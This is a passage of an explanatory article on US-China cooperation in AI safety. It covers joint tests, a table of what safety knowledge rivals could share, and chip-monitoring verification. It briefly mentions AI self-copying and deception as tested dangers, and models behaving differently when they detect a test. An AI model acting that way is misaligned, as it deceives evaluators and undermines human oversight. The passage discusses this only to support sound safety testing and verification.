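It is hard to show that any of this influenced governments. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for some of the dangers on the scientists' Beijing list, including self-copying and deception. But Western companies tested for similar dangers, so the laboratory could have taken them from elsewhere. The meetings have at least shown that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on the dangers, which makes it harder for either government to dismiss them as the other's propaganda.

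### What rivals can share

A government that wants to keep its lead can still share some safety knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, judges each kind of joint work by three dangers: that it advances harmful abilities, exposes sensitive information or gives a rival the chance to do damage. The paper finds that shared procedures and methods for verifying what a developer has done may be the most suitable subjects. Applying the same three tests to other kinds of safety work gives roughly this picture:

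| Knowledge | What a rival could gain | Suitable for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify a promise about AI | Little, if both sides design them | Yes |
| Warnings about incidents | Some knowledge of a model's abilities | Yes, without the technical details of unrepaired flaws |
| Procedures for testing | Better tests of its own models | Mostly |
| Questions from weapons and cyber tests | Hints for an attacker, or a way to train for the test | Rarely |
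| Training that makes models follow instructions | More useful models of its own | Least |

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected falls in the middle of the table. American testers could safely explain how many attempts they give a model, how they record its actions and how they check whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. They would be more reluctant to explain how they get the best performance out of a model, because a developer could use the same methods to make its product stronger. But a good test of dangerous abilities requires some of that knowledge, since a weak attempt to bring out an ability can make a dangerous model look safe.

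The two sides could also exchange test results instead of methods. If each tested the same open-weight model for a danger they had agreed on and compared scores, a large difference would show that one of them was making a mistake in its testing. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model.

Verification is the subject the two countries would be least tempted to exploit, but it is the hardest to put into practice. A device that recorded how long a group of chips worked together could help show whether a data centre was running a large training job, without revealing the code. But Chinese regulators, already suspicious of Nvidia's H20, would be unlikely to accept a monitoring device designed only by Americans. Engineers from both countries would have to build and inspect it together before their governments had agreed on any limit for it to enforce.
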